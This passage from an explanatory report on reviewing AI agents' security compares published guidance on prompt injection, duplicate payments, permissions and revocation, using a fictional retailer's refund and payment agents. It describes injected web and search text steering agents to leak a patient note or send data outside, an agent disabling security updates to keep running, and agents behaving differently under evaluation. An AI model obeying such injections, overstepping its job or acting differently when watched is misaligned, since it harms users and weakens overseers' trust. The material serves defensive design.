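This would bring back the `account` field from the first design. Fernhill has no record of customers' bank accounts, so code would have nothing to compare the number with. Asking the support lead to approve each transfer wouldn't help much, because the lead couldn't tell whose number it was either. Someone who had taken over a customer's Fernhill account could claim for that customer's orders and collect the money. The new tool would also need a credential that can make bank transfers, which the redesign removed.

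The benefit is small because refunds to cards rarely fail. According to Stripe, the card issuer usually credits a replacement card or, if there isn't one, pays the customer another way. Fernhill refuses the request, and a finance employee handles failed refunds after contacting the customer through details that were on file before the claim.

A gift card sent to a new email address should get the same answer, because anyone who receives the code can spend it. Adding the money to a gift card already on the customer's account is safer, because the customer can't change the destination during the conversation. Fernhill could consider this as a separate capability with its own limits and tests.

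## Do published guides ask these questions, and does asking them work?

If Fernhill had reviewed its refund tool with a published guide, it would have asked most of the same questions. But with most guides, it would probably have missed the double refund and might never have asked who supplied the account number.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced on 1 May. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), produced with the consultancy Capgemini and also published in May, includes a template for authorising an agent. AWS's *Appendix A* lists the 41 questions and 150 recommended practices in Amazon's guidance on building agents. OWASP (2025), a community of application security specialists, published a list of the ten main risks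 of AI agents, drawing on real incidents and expert opinion. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives the titles of several entries in that list.

OWASP lists risks, not questions, so its column shows the entries whose titles match each question. A dash means the titles alone don't show whether the list covers the question.

| Question | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | World Economic Forum | AWS | OWASP |
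|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' text | Controls wherever information enters | Users, systems and types of data, but not who can write to them | A control for every kind of input | Goal hijack, memory and context poisoning |
| Most harmful action | Actions ranked by impact, likelihood and reversibility | A register of consequential events | Extra checks on high-risk changes | Tool misuse, unexpected code execution |
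| Destination and amount | Not covered | Transaction limits only | Limits on values, but not who supplied them | – |
| Authority | A separate identity and minimal permissions for each agent | Permissions for each deployment | The agent's authority kept apart from the user's | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Approval | Designers or operators decide what needs it | A checkpoint and an approver for each event | Approval, with measures against overloaded reviewers | Human-agent trust exploitation |
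| Retries | Not covered | Not covered | Idempotency keys | – |
| Withdrawal | Expiring credentials | Tested revocation, and steps for retiring an agent | Off switches for single tools, short-lived credentials | – |

### What the guides neglect

Published guides give retries the least attention. The Five Eyes agencies discuss repeated messages only as an attack, in which someone records a message between agents and sends it again. They recommend checking that each message is fresh. An agent that retries a payment sends a fresh message under its own identity, so it would pass that check. This is a serious omission for any agent that makes payments, given how often even frontier models created duplicates in Li's LIMBO tests.

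AWS covers retries and rates the risk as high, but puts them in its reliability chapter, apart from the 30 security practices. If a company gives each chapter to a different team, the security team may never consider that a retry could make a payment twice. AWS's advice on withdrawing access is scattered too. *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, which recommends a way to switch off one tool while the rest of the agent keeps working, is also in the reliability chapter, while the advice to retire unused agents is under sustainability.

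The guides also say little about who supplied a value. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends checking model-generated values as carefully as those a user types, and having ordinary code enforce rules such as a maximum amount. These checks would catch an amount of £1,400 where the limit is £60, but not the forged Marlow invoice, because the thief's account number is valid and £4,080 is a normal amount. A team could also use them to compare the account with its supplier record, but it would have to think of that itself.

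AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* is the most practical of the guides on handling text from outsiders. It tells teams to list every input, including memory and messages from other agents, and to flag any that has no control. But it mainly recommends AWS's own filter, and a filter is weak protection against an attack that reads like office mail. Its advice to restrict the agent to approved sources is probably more useful.

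AWS suggests that teams start with the practices it rates as high risk, but it gives 90 of the 150 that rating, so the ratings don't narrow the work down much.

The guides do raise one question that belongs before the other seven, which is whether the job needs an agent. The World Economic Forum recommends an agent when a team can describe the goal and its limits but not the steps. If the steps are fixed, an ordinary program is more predictable. Alhindi's payments team was safer for this reason after a small program replaced the agent that read invoices. The Five Eyes agencies go further and recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An accounts assistant that pays suppliers would be hard to justify under that advice, whatever its safeguards.

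### The World Economic Forum's authorisation record

The Forum's template, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), is the closest of these to a formal authorisation record. It separates what an agent can do from what the company has authorised it to do. Each profile covers one use of an agent, so a company that uses the same agent for refunds and for supplier payments needs two profiles.

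A profile has seven sections. The entries for the accounts assistant are invented:

| Section | What the team records | Accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, limits and owner | Pays invoices that match an order, and never edits supplier records |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data and countries | Finance staff, the order database and UK bank payments |
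| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do freely, conditionally or never | Payment is conditional on a matching order |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The software that enforces each limit | Payment code that looks up the account and the amount |
| E. Evaluation evidence | Tests, pass marks and the evidence needed for more authority | No payment without an order in 200 test runs |
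| F. Monitoring, incidents and changes | Logs, failures and version history | Each payment, with the invoice that led to it |
| G. Sign-offs | Approvals, review dates and triggers for a new review | Head of finance, every six months |

The team fills it in over three phases:

1. During design, it completes sections A to C, plans the controls and chooses the tests. Every limit in C needs a technical control in D. The owner of the deployment and the person accountable for its risks must both approve the draft before engineers build it.
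2. During preparation, engineers build the controls and run the tests in a sandbox that resembles the live system. They also have to show that they can pause the agent, revoke its access and roll back its work. The agent goes live only after another round of approvals.
3. During operation, the owner records incidents and every significant change. Giving the agent more authority requires new test results and new approvals. When the company retires the agent, it revokes the agent's authority and hands its tasks to a person or another system.

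Section C includes the register of consequential events, where the team records why each event matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check applies, who approves it and where to escalate a problem. The check can be ordinary code instead of a person. When one agent calls another, the second may do only what both agents' profiles permit, the same rule that applies to delegated credentials.

This structure is good because it gives each risk a named owner, ties the test results to a particular version of the agent, and requires the team to practise revocation before launch. But a team could complete every section properly and still pay Marlow twice, because the template doesn't cover how the payment service recognises a repeat. The simplest fix is to add two columns to the register, one for who supplies each value and one for what identifies a retry.

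### Software that does part of the review

Cai and colleagues' auditing program, NeuroTaint, looks for paths from sources to sinks in the log of a run that has already happened:

1. It draws a graph of the text the agent read and where that text went, including into memory and back out in a later run.
2. For each call to a sink, it looks for the source's content in the call, by shared wording and by similar meaning.
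3. If it finds none, it removes or changes the source text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call.

In one test, a web page contained instructions for an agent to put a confidential patient note into a memo and reword it. None of the page's wording survived, but NeuroTaint matched the meaning. In another test, a search result contained instructions for the agent to send its findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The third step caught this because the search result had changed which tool the agent called.

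The team's own test scenarios used 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint's precision was 92.1%, so about 8 in 100 of its alerts were wrong. Its recall was 93.5%, so it missed 6 or 7 of every 100 real paths. Audits add about a quarter of a second for each unit of a run.

NeuroTaint needs a full log, including the model's intermediate reasoning, and a correct list of which tools are sources and sinks. Cai and colleagues left out attacks hidden in images and attacks that use look-alike characters. The program also can't find a path that no recorded run has taken, so it is little help before launch. After launch, someone still has to judge its alerts, because it detects harmless influence too, such as an honest invoice's effect on a payment.

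Toxic flow analysis starts from the agent's list of tools, not a log, so a team can use it earlier. It looks for combinations of tools that would let an outsider's text reach a dangerous action, which roughly automates the check for Willison's lethal trifecta. For the email assistant, it would flag `read_email` together with `send_email`.

The list of tools shows only what could happen. If the harness limits `send_email` to three colleagues, the analysis may raise a false alarm unless someone has recorded that limit. A mislabelled tool is worse, because it can hide a real path. ChainCaps was also sensitive to the quality of its tool descriptions.

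Neither method covers approval, retries or withdrawal, so a clean result answers only part of the review.

### Does asking the questions reduce harm?

The guides offer little evidence on whether asking these questions works. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends threat modelling, a structured attempt to work out who might attack a system and how, but cites no study of whether threat modelling reduces defects. The World Economic Forum based its template on workshops, interviews and working group meetings. It lists faster deployment and lower risk as outcomes the template is "intended to deliver", but reports no measurements of either.

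The evidence is much better for some of the design changes that a review can lead to, such as adding idempotency keys or giving approvers the relevant facts. Experiments show that these changes help once made, but not that a team with a list of questions will notice the problem, choose the right change and build it properly.

Research on ordinary software gives some indirect support for asking about sources and sinks. Livshits and Lam's program found real security errors by looking for paths from one to the other. But people in a meeting check only the paths they think of, whereas a program can check every path in the code.

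Three claims therefore rest on argument alone: that these seven questions are the right ones, that a written record improves decisions, and that a review makes an agent safer than spending the same hours on testing. The argument for the questions is fairly strong, since each corresponds to a demonstrated failure, but the argument for the record is weaker because a team can fill in a form without thinking.

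An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give many teams the same design with known flaws planted in it, such as an account number taken from a PDF and a job that keeps running after revocation. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get the questions. The others would spend the same time reviewing the design in their own way, so that extra time couldn't explain any difference. The researchers would count how many flaws each team found and how many it fixed correctly.

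A company has to decide before anyone runs that experiment. Suppose a review takes £1,000 of staff time, and there is a 10% chance that the design has a flaw that would cost £50,000. The expected loss is £5,000, so the review pays for itself if it reduces that loss by at least a fifth. That seems easy to achieve for a payment tool, but even a perfect review of a tool that saves drafts might cost more than the losses it prevented.

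### What a review misses

Three of the seven questions concern outsiders' text or the misuse of someone else's authority, so a team may think mainly about attackers. Agents also do harm when nobody is attacking them. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require a restart. No source check would prevent this. The reviewer can go through the list of harmful actions again, assuming that every input is honest and the agent has misunderstood its job. Caps, sandboxes and undo still work then, but a filter for malicious text doesn't.

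A tool can also change after the review. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends a register that gives each tool a fixed version and a date when its approval expires. AWS warns that some companies have the register only as a document and don't enforce it, so their agents keep using tools that nobody has reviewed. When a tool runs on another company's server, the operator can change the program without changing its name or description. Even an enforced version number can miss such a change, but the expiry date still means someone has to review the tool again.

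Actions that nobody listed are the hardest to guard against. The Five Eyes agencies expect agents to combine tools in sequences their designers didn't foresee, and the Forum warns that a group of agents can break a policy even when each agent has passed its own checks. The harness should refuse every call that the team hasn't explicitly allowed, because a list of forbidden actions stops only what somebody thought to forbid. But refusing unknown calls doesn't catch an unexpected use of a permitted tool, such as the calendar invitation that carried an attacker's message after `send_email` was removed.

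Tests fill some of these gaps, but *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. Tests that go straight to the code that enforces a limit, like most of Fernhill's, avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the model does.

### When to review again

The agencies describe an imaginary procurement agent whose company checked its permissions only at launch. Other agents came to rely on it, and an attacker who took over a minor tool could then approve payments. A scheduled review isn't enough to prevent this, since much can change before it happens. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* says many companies review agents as often as they review employees' accounts, perhaps once a year, although agents' permissions can change much faster.

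A team doesn't have to repeat the whole review after every change. It can start with the question that the change affects most:

| Change | Question to start with | What may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, or new functions in an old one | Most harmful action | Every existing source may be able to steer it |
| A new source, or memory switched on | Outsiders' text | More people can attempt an injection |
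| A new model, including a fallback | Outsiders' text | Resistance to injection, and how the model handles errors |
| A new group of users | Authority | The agent may be able to read things that they can't |
| A new permission | Authority | The agent can do more, and there is more to revoke |
| A higher limit | Most harmful action | The largest loss |
| A new payment or email service | Retries | The new service may not accept keys, or may forget them sooner |
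| An incident or near miss | The one whose answer was wrong | Other agents may have the same fault |
| The review date passes | All seven | Small changes may have added up |

An agent with s sources and k sinks has s × k source-sink pairs to consider. With 9 sources and 6 sinks, that is 54 pairs. Adding a seventh sink creates 9 new pairs, and adding a tenth source instead creates 6, so reviewing only the new pairs is much quicker than the first review. The reviewer still has to consider what private data could travel along each new path.

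New permissions need particular care because developers often grant them as bug fixes. An agent gets an "access denied" error, a developer grants the missing permission, and the agent works again. AWS describes how repeated fixes like this gradually give an agent far more access than it needs, without any single review catching it. The developer should first find out why the agent tried the action, since the refusal may have been correct.

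Software can detect many of these changes. The Forum wants its profiles to become machine-readable so that a program can compare versions and enforce the limits. More simply, the harness can save a hash of the tool list, tool descriptions, model name, permissions and memory settings when the team approves the agent. If the hash differs at the start of a run, the harness disables the affected capability until someone reviews the change.

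The hash won't change when a company opens its internal ticket form to the public. The agent has the same tools, permissions and model as before, but any stranger can now write to it. So each source needs an owner who knows that an agent reads it and tells the review team before letting anyone new write to it.
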